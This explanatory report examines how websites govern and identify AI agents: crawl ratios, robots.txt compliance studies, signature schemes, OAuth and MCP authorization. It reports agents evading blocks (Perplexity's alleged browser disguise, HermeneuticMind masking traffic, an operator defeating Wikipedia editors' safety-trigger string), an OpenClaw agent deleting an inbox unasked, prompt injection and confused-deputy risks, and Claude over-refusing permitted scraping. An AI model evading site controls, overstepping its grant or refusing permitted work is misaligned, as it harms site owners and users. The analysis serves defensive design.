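Cloudflare divides the number of pages a company crawls by the number of visitors it sends back. For most of 2025, Anthropic's ratio was between about 25,000 and 100,000 to one. Google's was between about 3 and 30 to one. These ratios include pages crawled for training, so they don't measure how much advertising revenue a newspaper loses when a reader sends an agent to fetch an article.

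Pattison and colleagues argue that an agent that ignores advertisements does nothing worse than a user reading the page with an ad blocker, which is already allowed. They add that complaints about ignored advertisements are unconvincing from large platforms that have themselves been accused of repackaging publishers' work and taking the revenue.

The ad-blocker comparison overlooks that a reader who blocks advertisements still visits the newspaper, sees its name and may eventually subscribe. Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) lists lost clicks and lost chances to win subscribers among the harms to news sites. "No more, no less" has a similar problem, because a human reader of a free article gives attention instead of money, and an agent has no attention to give. Bandara and colleagues suggest that agents could carry advertisements back to their users, but concede that the companies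 behind the agents have little incentive to show them.

Payment is the other remedy. Small charges for single articles were always awkward because readers had to decide whether each one was worth the price. Pattison and colleagues think an agent could make that decision for them. Cloudflare already sells a system in which a site responds to a crawler with a price, and the crawler must agree to pay to get the page. According to Tech Times, Cloudflare's customers send more than a billion of these payment demands a day. That figure doesn't show how many crawlers pay, and Cloudflare, which handles the payments, gains if site owners conclude that charging bots is the future.

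Pattison and colleagues don't seem entirely settled on whether protecting advertising revenue is a legitimate reason to block agents. They say it may turn out not to be, but later say that if the revenue disappears before new ways of paying mature, the proportionality principle permits restrictions based on cost. A local newspaper could fairly rely on the second statement for several years.

### Cover for training crawlers

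Site owners also fear that a rule made for users' agents would let in the much larger number of crawlers that collect training data. Cloudflare estimated that, at peak in 2025, training crawlers produced up to 32 times as much traffic as visits prompted by users' questions. SecurityBrief UK gives a figure of 25 times for what appears to be the same comparison. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking AI crawlers, and its estimate covers only sites on its own network. The estimate is also for a peak, and visits prompted by users grew rapidly over the year.

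TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, reports that training accounted for 47% of AI crawler requests in the third quarter of 2026. Search and user requests together made up about 12%, up from about 3% a year earlier.

Pattison and colleagues reply that their principles would make the two easier to separate. Under them, a crawler that doesn't identify itself and its principal gets no protection, and a site may block it. An agent that collects training data while booking a table has gone beyond what its user authorised.

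A site can identify a visitor without knowing what the visitor's developer will later do with the page. Some companies also use one program for several purposes, and Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) attributes more than 36% of crawler activity to programs that mix search, agent use and training. A site can't serve people's agents while keeping its pages out of training if the same program does both jobs. Until developers use separate programs and accept some outside check on what happens to the data, site owners have good reason to be suspicious.

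In the meantime, more of them are refusing. Elbeyoglu (2026), in *AI Bot Traffic by Country*, found in Cloudflare's data that sites turned away 17% of requests from AI bots in October 2026, up from 10% in July. (Elbeyoglu runs a company that sells search-optimisation tools.)

### TomWikiAssist and places meant for people

Anyone may edit Wikipedia, which makes it a good test of whether a person's permission passes to an agent. In the first week of March 2026, an account called TomWikiAssist began editing and creating articles. Its operator had told it to contribute to articles it found interesting, according to Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia’s AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026).

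The fullest report is The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the writing as AI-generated on March 6. When they raised this, the account replied that it was an agent built on Anthropic's model Claude and posted a notice saying so. Wikipedia's rules already prohibited using AI to write articles from scratch. One editor stopped the agent by posting a string of characters designed to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and another blocked the account.

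Less than a week later, the editor who had blocked the account asked on its discussion page what the account had been for. The agent answered at length and named its alleged operator, although nobody had asked for one. Another editor tried the string again, but this time it failed. An editor later found evidence that the operator had changed the code. The agent then posted a complaint accusing editors of incivility and harassment, and lost the right to edit even its own discussion page. It later published blog posts about the episode.

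The articles weren't terrible, and The Wikipedian calls one of them, on a site for long-term wagers, a competent summary. But volunteers had to check the work and then deal with the argument. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed a stricter rule that Wikipedia adopted on March 20, said an agent can "just run wild 24 hours per day" (quoted in Reporters' Lab, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

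Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles for two reasons. One such agent is manageable, but hundreds could overwhelm the reviewers, and some places online exist for people to deal with one another. Pattison and colleagues would treat the second reason as exceptional and expect a site to justify it, since any shop could otherwise exclude agents by declaring itself a place for humans.

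Wikipedia can meet that demand fairly easily. A speed limit wouldn't have helped, because the agent edited at about the pace of a person. The delegation argument was also weak here, because it depends on the agent carrying out its user's choices, and the operator had let the software choose the articles. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which the agent wrote, "I chose them." But the ban concerns writing, and nothing in the episode would justify stopping a reader's agent from looking something up.

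The case also exposes a problem with transparency. TomWikiAssist admitted it was an agent, and editors blocked it. On March 19, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and disguised its traffic as coming from home internet connections. They blocked it too, but they had to detect it first. If agents gain nothing by identifying themselves, their developers have a reason to stop disclosing them. Pattison and colleagues propose giving access to agents that identify themselves, but that is a weak incentive on a site that has good grounds to refuse all agents.

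### Autonomy and unequal agents

Mitchell and others argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. Pattison and colleagues take the dangers seriously, including fraud, collusion between agents and failures that spread from one agent to another. But they defend only agents that act within a set scope, with authenticated credentials and duties to their users. They say companies are building agents anyway, so the question is whether those agents may enter the large platforms.

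An agent that books one flight and asks before paying is indeed far from fully autonomous, though one told to edit whatever it finds interesting is much closer. The reply also leaves out that running an agent unsupervised becomes more useful as more sites admit agents. Someone who shares Mitchell's worry could therefore reasonably want sites to keep requiring a human at some points, such as payment or publication.

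The other objection is that people with better agents will gain at the expense of everyone else. Pattison and colleagues cite early studies in which agents of different ability negotiated with each other and the weaker ones predictably lost. If a landlord's agent bargains better than a tenant's, the tenant pays more rent and may never learn why. Proposed remedies include a basic agent service for everyone and credentials that would let an agent deal only with others of similar ability.

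Pattison and colleagues expect no easy solution. They point out that platforms already have great power over their users, and that agents could reduce it even while creating new inequalities. For example, a cheap agent may get its user a better fare from the airline than the user would have found alone, but still lose the last cheap seat to an expensive agent. For scarce things such as concert tickets, a site can remove much of the expensive agent's advantage by drawing lots among everyone who applies within a day. It has no such simple remedy when two agents negotiate a rent or a salary in private.

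## How do websites set rules for agents and recognise them?

A site that wants to admit some agents and refuse others has to identify its visitors and publish rules that software can read. The oldest way to publish such rules is robots.txt, a text file that the engineer Martijn Koster proposed in 1994 for the crawlers of the time. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) describes how the practice spread quickly. In 2022 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formalised it as RFC 9309.

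### Reading a robots.txt file

The file sits at a fixed address at the top of a site, so a crawler knows where to look before it requests anything else. An airline might publish this one:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Disallow: /search
Allow: /search/help

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Each group of rules starts with the name of the crawler it applies to. A crawler looks for its own name first and uses the group marked with an asterisk only if its name isn't listed. GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, has its own group, which disallows every address beginning with a slash. All addresses on the site begin that way, so GPTBot should stay off the whole site.

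Suppose a crawler called FareBot, which the file doesn't name, is about to fetch the page /search/help. Both "/search" (7 characters) and "/search/help" (12 characters) match the start of that address. Under RFC 9309 the longer match applies, so FareBot may fetch the page. The address /search?to=OSL matches only the shorter rule, so FareBot should not fetch the fare search. A crawler with its own group follows only that group and not the general one, which surprises some site owners. If the airline gave FareBot a group that closed only /images/, FareBot would no longer have to avoid /account/.

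The crawler applies these rules itself. The airline's server will send a fare page to any program that requests it, whether or not the program has read the rules. RFC 9309 states that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", so a site that needs to protect a page has to use a login or a block. Listing a private folder in the file may help an attacker find it.

The system worked for a long time because both sides gained from it. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the big search engines have consistently followed the file, while scrapers that want as much data as possible often ignore it.

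### How often agents comply

TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge bots, regularly counts bot visits to pages that robots.txt disallows. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that these made up 13.3% of AI bot visits in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that TollBit found 30% of AI bot scrapes bypassed the rules in the fourth quarter. The share was about 15% in the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026). That figure covers only European sites and only agents that fetch a page in response to a user's question, so it doesn't show that behaviour improved.

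TollBit counts every request to a page that robots.txt disallows as a bypass, even if the agent's operator never promised to follow the file. Operators disagree about whether the file applies to them. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity exempt fetches that a user requested. Anthropic states that all three of its bots respect the file. OpenAI removed a similar commitment for ChatGPT-User from its documentation in December 2025.

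The counts also make agents that few site owners have heard of look more compliant than they are, because fewer sites have written rules for them to break. Only 9% of European sites close their pages to Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America. More sites name ChatGPT-User than any other agent of its type, and it also reached closed pages on the most sites.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that bots complied less as the rules in robots.txt became stricter, from a request to slow down to a complete ban. Crawlers that check how sites rank in search results complied most, closely followed by AI assistants and AI search crawlers. Some of that compliance may have been accidental, since a slow bot can satisfy a speed limit without reading the file. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same research as showing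 that AI search crawlers rarely check robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites research in which part of the apparent non-compliance came from other programs using an AI bot's name.

Chen and colleagues avoided that problem by running their own test sites in the autumn of 2026. They asked each AI service about a page with a unique address and logged the resulting requests. For 99.9% of its page requests, Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the previous hour. The researchers saw no such request from ChatGPT-User, and none they could attribute to the fetcher of xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot. The test sites' robots.txt allowed everything, so the experiment shows which fetchers check the rules, but not whether Anthropic's would obey a restriction. No service waited when a server returned an error that specified how long to wait before retrying.

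Anyone can also build an agent from a general-purpose model and a tool for fetching pages, in which case compliance depends largely on the model. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *ScrapeBench*, gave six models such a tool and told them to scrape the landing pages of 1,626 popular sites that prohibit scraping. When the prompt didn't mention rules, five of the models almost never held back, and Grok did so on 11% of the sites. Two other prompts produced these compliance rates:

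| Model | Rules pasted into the prompt, with a legal warning | Told to ignore the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 62.7% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.6% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 59.7% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 Max | 13.8% | 1.7% |

Claude refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibited scraping, but under the same prompt it also refused to scrape 98.5% of the sites that had no prohibition, so it was probably reacting to the word "ignore" and not to the sites' rules. Links to the rules helped much less than the full text, and few users will paste a site's terms of service into every request. Imperial and colleagues also tested 180 people, who complied about as rarely as the agents did.

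The benchmark is strict. It counts one visit to a landing page as a violation, and it treats a site as prohibiting scraping if its robots.txt excludes a named AI crawler, such as Anthropic's ClaudeBot. A user who asks an agent to read one public page could reasonably think that a rule against ClaudeBot doesn't cover that request. But on 1,024 of the 1,626 sites, the prohibition appears only in the terms of service, so an agent that relied on robots.txt alone would miss it.

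### Cloudflare and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over compliance began in August 2025, when Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, of using undeclared crawlers. Cloudflare had registered new domains that no search engine listed and closed them to all bots. When it asked Perplexity about these sites, it received detailed answers. In the same test, ChatGPT read robots.txt and stopped crawling. According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests arrived from a program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare estimated that this program made 3 to 6 million requests a day. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the traffic.

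A Perplexity spokesperson dismissed the accusation as a sales pitch and denied that the bot belonged to the company. Perplexity later said that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a service that runs cloud browsers for many customers. It said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day, and argued that fetching a page to answer a user's question is not crawling.

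If Perplexity is right about BrowserBase, Cloudflare's estimate was at least 66 times too high. But that would not explain how Perplexity could describe sites closed to every bot. The argument about users' questions does address this, but it is an argument for ignoring robots.txt, not for posing as a person's browser after a site has blocked the declared bot. Outsiders couldn't easily tell who had sent the requests, because a browser name and changing network addresses don't identify the sender.

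### Stating preferences about use

A site can use robots.txt to keep a crawler away from a page, but not to let it in on condition that it doesn't train a model on what it finds. An IETF working group is trying to fill that gap. In the August 2026 draft, Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define two categories. One is training a generative model, and the other is search, meaning an application that directs people to the page with a link and perhaps a short excerpt. A site that wants to appear in search results but not in training data would write:

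```
train-ai=n, search=y
```

If two statements about the same page conflict, the refusal wins. If a site says nothing about a use, its preference counts as unknown.

This vocabulary has no category for what most user-authorised agents do. An agent that reads an article and summarises it for its user isn't training a model, and the definition of search excludes summaries, so the site's preference would be unknown. The group couldn't agree on a longer vocabulary, so the chairs asked for a minimal one, according to IETF meeting notes. IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page gave August 2026 as the target for a proposed standard, but that month's draft still carried a warning that the group had not reached consensus on it. Keller and Thomson state that preferences are not a security mechanism.

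Cloudflare has moved faster by acting alone. Its Content-Signal line for robots.txt lets a site set separate preferences for search, training and AI input (the use of pages that a model reads to answer a question). *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes that Cloudflare announced that it would add the line to the files it manages for customers. In July 2026 Cloudflare added a preference about what a visitor may keep. A site can allow an agent to interact but store nothing, to index and quote with a link, or to summarise and reproduce everything. PPC Land reports that customers with managed files get the middle setting automatically. The line may therefore become common without many site owners choosing it.

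### Rules for clicking

Agents that book and post need rules about actions as well as reading. Marro and colleagues propose a file called agent-permissions.json, in which a site lists what agents may do on its pages. The airline could include this rule:

```
{
  "verb": "click_element",
  "selector": "#pay",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true }
}
```

The selector identifies the button named "pay", using the same notation that web designers use to pick out part of a page. The rule lets an agent press the button only after a person has confirmed. Other rules can set a limit, such as ten posts an hour, or forbid a click altogether. The software that operates the browser checks the file before each click, so the restriction works even if the model did not account for it. The file gives a harness some of the information it lacks when the model returns "click [1582]",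 because the site has marked which button spends money.

When a rule doesn't correspond to a single button, the site writes it as a guideline in plain language, such as "MUST NOT hold more than two unpaid seats". The harness passes these guidelines to the model, which has to interpret them and may get them wrong. A hostile site could also disguise a prompt injection as a guideline, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the whole file as untrusted. The file can also direct agents to a programming interface, which is usually more reliable than clicking.

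So far the proposal consists mainly of the format and two tools, a library that helps agents follow the file and a program that generates it from a site owner's instructions. Marro and colleagues describe adoption as still to come. They expect shops, booking services and government sites to benefit most, and concede that sites funded by advertising have less reason to use it. Developers might support it because agents that follow the rules should be blocked less often, but, as with robots.txt, nothing forces them to.

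### Paying per fetch

Some sites would rather charge agents than refuse them. The designers of the web reserved a response code for this in 1992, 402 "Payment Required", but sites came to rely on advertising and subscriptions before anyone made much use of it. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) describes a system that revives the idea by requiring a crawler to agree to a site's price before it gets the page.

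The test sites of Chen and colleagues exposed a weakness in charging by the fetch. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI keep copies of the pages they fetch and use them to answer other users' questions. In the tests, OpenAI's copies typically lasted about 30 minutes, and those of Anthropic and xAI could last a day or more. Suppose people put one question a minute about a popular article to a single service, and the publisher charges one cent per fetch:

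| How long the service keeps its copy | Fetches in a day | Questions answered | Publisher's income |
|---|---|---|---|
| It keeps no copy | 1,440 | 1,440 | $14.40 |
| 30 minutes | 48 | 1,440 | $0.48 |
| 24 hours | 1 | 1,440 | $0.01 |

Fewer fetches mean less load on the server, but the publisher can't see how many answers each fetch was used for. Publishers can normally use the Cache-Control header to limit how long others reuse a page. The three services largely ignored it, although Anthropic began respecting its strictest setting on the test sites partway through the experiment.

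Cloudflare has started to change its model. Its *Making AI search smarter* announces a research programme that would pay creators when an AI service uses their work in an answer. That would fix the problem in the table, but publishers would need a way to check the AI company's figures, because only the company knows which pages it used in an answer.

### Why names and addresses are weak evidence

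To charge one visitor and admit another, a site must be able to tell them apart. Every request contains a user-agent string, a line of text that names the visitor's software, but the software can put anything there. A scraper can use Googlebot's name, and xAI's fetcher uses the name of an ordinary browser. An agent can also send a browser's name for reasons other than disguise. An agent that works in its user's own browser normally sends that browser's string, and many pages display properly only if they recognise the browser.

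A network address is harder to fake because the site's reply has to reach it. Some operators publish their addresses so that sites can check incoming requests against them. But an operator that rents computers from a cloud company shares addresses with the company's other customers, and an address it rents today may have been used by a spammer last month. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is expensive and takes specialist knowledge. Addresses can also make an agent look like an ordinary reader. When Chen and colleagues checked 100 random requests from xAI's fetcher, only 38 came from hosting companies, and the fetcher's traffic as a whole came from more than a thousand networks. A site that blocked all those networks would shut out ordinary readers too.

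### Web Bot Auth, step by step

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that replaces the self-declared name with a signature. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. The agent's operator generates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed address on its own domain.
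3. Before each request, the agent's software writes a short text that includes the name of the site, the address of the operator's directory, and the times when the signature begins and expires. It signs this text with the private key.
4. The agent sends the request with three extra headers. Signature-Agent tells the site where to find the directory, Signature-Input lists what the signature covers, and Signature contains the signature itself.
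5. The site's server fetches the directory, unless it has a recent copy, and picks out the right key. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.
6. If the signature is valid, the site applies whatever policy it has for that operator.

Suppose the agent looking for a flight to Oslo belongs to an invented operator at agent.example. Its request to the airline might look like this, with the long codes shortened:

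```
GET /fares?to=OSL HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");created=1790000000;
    expires=1790000300;keyid="NFcW...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:gHzp...:
```

The server reads the Signature-Agent header and fetches the key directory from agent.example. It finds the key whose fingerprint matches "NFcW..." and rebuilds the signed text from the method (GET), the site (airline.example), the path (/fares) and the other listed items. If the signature matches this text, someone with a private key belonging to agent.example signed the request. The two times are 300 seconds apart, so the signature is valid for five minutes.

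A thief who copied the request could resend it during those five minutes, but couldn't use it to buy a ticket with a POST request to /book, because the method and path would no longer match the signed ones. The thief could still change the destination, since the signed path leaves out everything after the question mark. Operators can prevent this by signing the full address. The proposal requires a signature to cover only the site's name, the Signature-Agent header, the times and the key's details. A signature that covered only these would work for any page on the airline's site until it expired.

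Stolen keys are a bigger problem because Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke a key immediately. The operator can remove the key from the directory, but sites keep accepting it until they refresh their copies. That could take a day with Meunier and Major's sample directory.

The specification is still a draft. The current version, dated September 1, 2026, is the first that the IETF's working group has adopted, and it expires on March 5, 2027 unless the group updates or replaces it. An early plan for the group called for a finished specification by April 2026. Some operators haven't waited, and OpenAI already signs its ChatGPT agent's requests using the underlying signature standard.

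### What a valid signature doesn't show

The scheme is for operators who want sites to recognise them. The signature ties a request to whoever controls agent.example. Meunier and Major state that it does not show that the operator is honest or that the request is authorised. A scraper can register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If sites block it, it can register another domain the next day.

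An honest operator's agent can also misbehave with a valid signature. If a prompt injection makes the Oslo agent book ten seats, its software will sign all ten requests. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) argue more generally in *AI Identity* that verifying what an agent is doesn't guarantee what it will do, because the same model may respond differently to the same input. The signature also doesn't show that any user asked for the booking, so a website needs separate proof of delegation to establish that.

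All of the operator's agents also share the signature from agent.example. Suppose 10,000 people use the service and one person's agent keeps reserving seats without paying. If that agent has logged in, the airline can block its account. Otherwise, the airline may have to either tolerate the unpaid reservations or block all 10,000 people's agents.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024), by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and others, proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own ID, much as each aircraft has a registration number. The ID would link to information about the instance and about other systems of the same kind, such as safety certificates, past incidents and whom to contact to shut it down. A website could then report a single agent, and the operator could stop it without affecting other customers. Chan and his colleagues think IDs make most sense where a system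 could do a lot of damage, for example by moving money or contacting people. Sites could encourage adoption by blocking agents without an ID from taking such actions.

Instances of an AI model are harder to track than aircraft. Otsuka and colleagues note that many copies of the same model can run at once, and argue that nobody can ensure each ID belongs to only one instance without tying it to particular hardware. Otherwise, two agents could share an ID, and the operator might stop the wrong one. People who run openly available models on their own computers could also decline to register.

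### Proving authorisation without giving a name

The more precisely an ID identifies an agent, the more it reveals about the agent's user. Bandara and colleagues propose that agents state in each request who they are, which human they represent and what they intend to do. A person can now read a hospital's page about HIV without giving their name, but if their agent had to send it, the hospital's records would link their name to that page. For this reason, Meunier and Major advise operators not to tie a signing key to an individual.

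That advice protects customers of large operators better than people who run their own agents. A signed request from a service with a million users reveals little about which of them sent it. Someone who runs an agent at home and publishes the key on a personal domain is the only user behind that signature, so sites could track that person across the web by comparing records.

A blind signature can prove that somebody approved a visitor without revealing who the visitor is, because the issuer signs a token without seeing it. In an example with very small numbers, the issuer's public key is 3, its secret key is 7, and each calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 33.

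- The agent picks the token 5 and a random number, 2. It hides the token by calculating 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
- The issuer checks that the user has an account and signs by calculating 7⁷, which leaves 28.
- The agent divides 28 by its random number and gets 14, which is the issuer's signature on the token 5.
- The agent shows the site 5 and 14. The site calculates 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

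The issuer saw 7 and 28, and the site saw 5 and 14. Even if they share these numbers, they can't match the visit to the user, because a different random number would have hidden the same token differently. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, uses blind signatures as one of its methods.

An issuer can also limit how much each person's agent does. If it gives every traveller 20 single-use tokens a day and the airline accepts one token per fare search, an agent attempting 840 searches will run out, and the airline still won't know whose agent it was. But if an anonymous agent posts abuse, the site can refuse further tokens from that issuer but can't identify the person responsible. Anonymous tokens therefore suit reading and searching better than payments or posting, where a victim may later need to find whoever was responsible.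 Web Bot Auth doesn't include anonymous tokens, and an agent that used both would still reveal its operator.

### Who decides which agents count

Tokens and signatures help only if sites trust the organisations behind them. A small site can't investigate thousands of operators, so it will probably rely on a company that does this for many sites. That company could make it harder for new bots to gain access. The people who planned Web Bot Auth anticipated this danger. Under the WebBotAuthN Working Group's *Draft Charter*, the group was to watch for barriers to new bots and avoid creating new "choke points" around their identity.

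Under this design, an operator needs no licence or central registration, only a domain and a key, which together cost far less than a block of network addresses. However, the standard gives sites no way to tell each other that an agent has behaved well. A new operator therefore has to earn trust at each site separately, unless a large intermediary vouches for it everywhere.

More than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare's network. The company keeps a list of verified bots, sorts them into categories and handles payments from crawlers. One of its employees wrote the Web Bot Auth draft with someone from Google, which runs agents of its own. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) defends the company's default settings as what most site owners would want, and customers can change them. Cloudflare also sees attacks across millions of sites, so it can probably judge a bot better than a shop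 owner reading server logs can.

The same reach makes Cloudflare's mistakes more harmful. PPC Land quotes Cloudflare describing the loss of its trusted status as "a deterrent with teeth", and an operator that Cloudflare had misjudged would face the same penalty. Pattison and colleagues' transparency principle would help somewhat by requiring sites to explain whom they block, but operators also need somewhere to appeal. Under the July 2026 policy, Cloudflare continues to block unverified bots by default. A student can publish a key for a well-behaved agent in an afternoon, but many sites will still block the agent before their owners know it exists.

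## How can a user give an agent some authority without giving it all?

An airline can learn from an operator's signature which company runs an agent, but not what the user has allowed the agent to do. Many users never set a limit. They let the agent work in a browser where they are already logged in, so it can do whatever they can.

### An agent in the user's own browser

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people install on a computer and instruct through WhatsApp, Telegram or another chat app. OpenClaw's *Browser profiles* describes three ways the agent can browse. By default, it uses a separate browser without the user's logins. It can also attach to the user's own Chrome, where it has those logins, but someone must be at the computer the first time to approve Chrome's permission request. The third option is a Chrome extension, which also gives OpenClaw the user's logins but works with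 nobody at the computer.

The extension is convenient for someone on a train who wants the agent to move a dentist's appointment, but the same browser may also be logged in to their bank. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* warns that an agent attached to the user's Chrome "can act as you" wherever that browser profile has access. Users can restrict the extension to selected tabs, although OpenClaw recommends all tabs when someone first connects a personal browser. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can also use Gmail or any other web app the user is logged in to.

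The problem extends to files. IMDA's *Case Study* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, explains that OpenClaw inherits the privileges of the computer account used to install it. Unless the user turns on its sandbox, OpenClaw can open any file the user can, including stored keys and tokens.

Telling the agent to be careful is a weak safeguard. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a case in which the software compressed a long conversation and lost the safety instructions. The agent then deleted the user's entire inbox without asking. A credential that didn't permit deletion would have prevented this even without the instructions.

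Hiding a password from an agent prevents the agent from leaking it, but doesn't limit what the agent can do once it has logged in to the whole account. *Claude can now enter all your passwords for you* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that Claude can enter a user's passwords without seeing them. IMDA recommends a similar arrangement, in which the agent sends a placeholder and a separate service replaces it with the real credential.

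### Limited permission through OAuth

OAuth is a widely used standard for giving software part of a person's access. It predates language-model agents. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, give the example of a calendar service that needs to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. Suppose instead that an agent needs to read the user's calendar to find a free Friday for the trip to Oslo:

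1. The agent's software opens the calendar company's authorization server, the system that issues permissions, in the user's browser. It states who it is and which scope it wants, such as "calendar:read". It also sends the hash of a random secret.
2. The user logs in on the calendar company's own page, so the agent never needs the password. A consent screen names the agent and lists what it wants to do.
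3. If the user agrees, the server returns a code that works once.
4. The agent's software exchanges the code for an access token and reveals the random secret. A thief who intercepted the code couldn't use it without the secret.
5. The agent attaches the token to each request. The calendar's server lets it read Friday's appointments but refuses to let it delete one, because the scope doesn't cover deletion.
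6. The token expires, perhaps after an hour. The agent may also have a refresh token, which it can exchange for a new access token without asking the user again.
7. The user can revoke the permission on the calendar company's website, and the authorization server then refuses to renew it.

This is much better than sharing a browser, but the two methods don't combine well. An agent that controls the user's logged-in browser could open the consent screen and click "Allow" itself, and the calendar company couldn't easily tell that the user hadn't made the choice.

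### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools. A company runs an MCP server that offers functions such as reading a file, and the agent's software connects to it as a client. The current rules, in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), apply OAuth to these connections.

Dissanayaka (2026), in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, follows an assistant that has to fetch a board presentation from a file store it has never used. Its first request carries no token, so the file store refuses and tells it where to find the right authorization server. The assistant sends the user there to consent and names the file store as the place where it will use the token. The authorization server then issues a token for that file store alone. If the assistant later tries to change a file, it might receive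 this reply:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
    scope="files:write"
```

The reply includes the missing scope, so the assistant can ask the user for it. The MCP term for this is step-up authorization. It lets an agent start with very little authority and request more when a task requires it.

Tying each token to one server stops a malicious weather tool from taking the token an agent sent it and using it on the file store. Dissanayaka, who works for the identity software company WSO2, calls this kind of exploit the most common in production. MCP servers are also forbidden to forward a client's token to another service. If the file store relies on an outside search service, it has to obtain its own credential for that service.

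Step-up authorization mostly adds permissions. Under the rules, an agent that asks for a new scope should request its earlier scopes again so that it doesn't lose them. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) presents this as helpful for long tasks that involve several systems. It also means an assistant that needed to change one file in the morning may still be able to change files in the afternoon.

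This protection doesn't cover every server either, because authorization is optional in MCP. Servers that run locally on the user's machine are supposed to get their credentials from the machine instead of through this process, so a local tool may use a powerful key that the user saved months ago.

### Identifying the user, the agent and the grant

An ordinary OAuth token doesn't necessarily identify a site's visitor as an agent, which can matter even when the access is legitimate. South and colleagues imagine a doctor's agent that can read text but can't process video. It logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's credentials and receives the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment, but bases its diagnosis on the text alone. It adds a standard warning, which the doctor overlooks. With information about the agent's limits, the portal could have prompted a person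 to review the video.

South and colleagues propose three linked credentials:

| Credential | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| User's ID token | Who the user is, according to a login provider such as Google |
| Agent-ID token | Which agent this is, and perhaps its abilities and limits |
| Delegation token | What this user allows this agent to do, until when, and where to check for revocation |

The first token is the one people already use when they log in to one site through another. To get the second, the user registers the agent with the login provider, or the agent's vendor does so automatically. The user then signs the third, the delegation token, which contains references to the other two, such as their hashes.

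A site that receives all three tokens checks that the ID tokens are genuine and that the user signed the delegation token. It compares the references, so nobody can attach one agent's grant to another agent. It also checks that the grant is still valid and covers the request.

The user could also give the same assistant separate credentials for work and home, so that the work account rejects requests made for personal errands. This reduces privacy, because a login provider that takes part in every check can record which services the agent visits. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative, which let an agent reveal only the facts a site needs. These would need more work to match OAuth's established tools for renewal and revocation.

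### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Narrow tokens follow least privilege, an old rule of computer security that gives a program only the authority its job requires. IMDA applies the rule to OpenClaw by advising people to run several agents with narrow roles and dedicated accounts. Someone who hijacks the calendar agent then can't use it to reach the company's code.

Least privilege limits the damage a misled program can do, but it doesn't prevent anyone from misleading the program. In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. It had permission to write in a system directory that held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One customer named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer wasn't allowed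 to change that file, but the compiler was, and it used its own permission to carry out the request. Hardy called this the confused deputy problem.

An agent in a group chat can make the same mistake. According to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, everyone who can message a tool-using agent shares its authority. If a manager connects an agent to the team's chat, an intern could ask it for the salary spreadsheet, and the agent might open the file using the manager's access. Prompt injection can cause the same mistake. Model Context Protocol's *Security best practices* lists the confused deputy first among attacks.

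Capability-based security addresses the problem by joining the name of a thing to the permission to use it. A capability is a reference to a specific object that its holder can use but can't forge. Under this system, Hardy's customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name. The customer would have had no capability for the billing file, so couldn't have passed one on.

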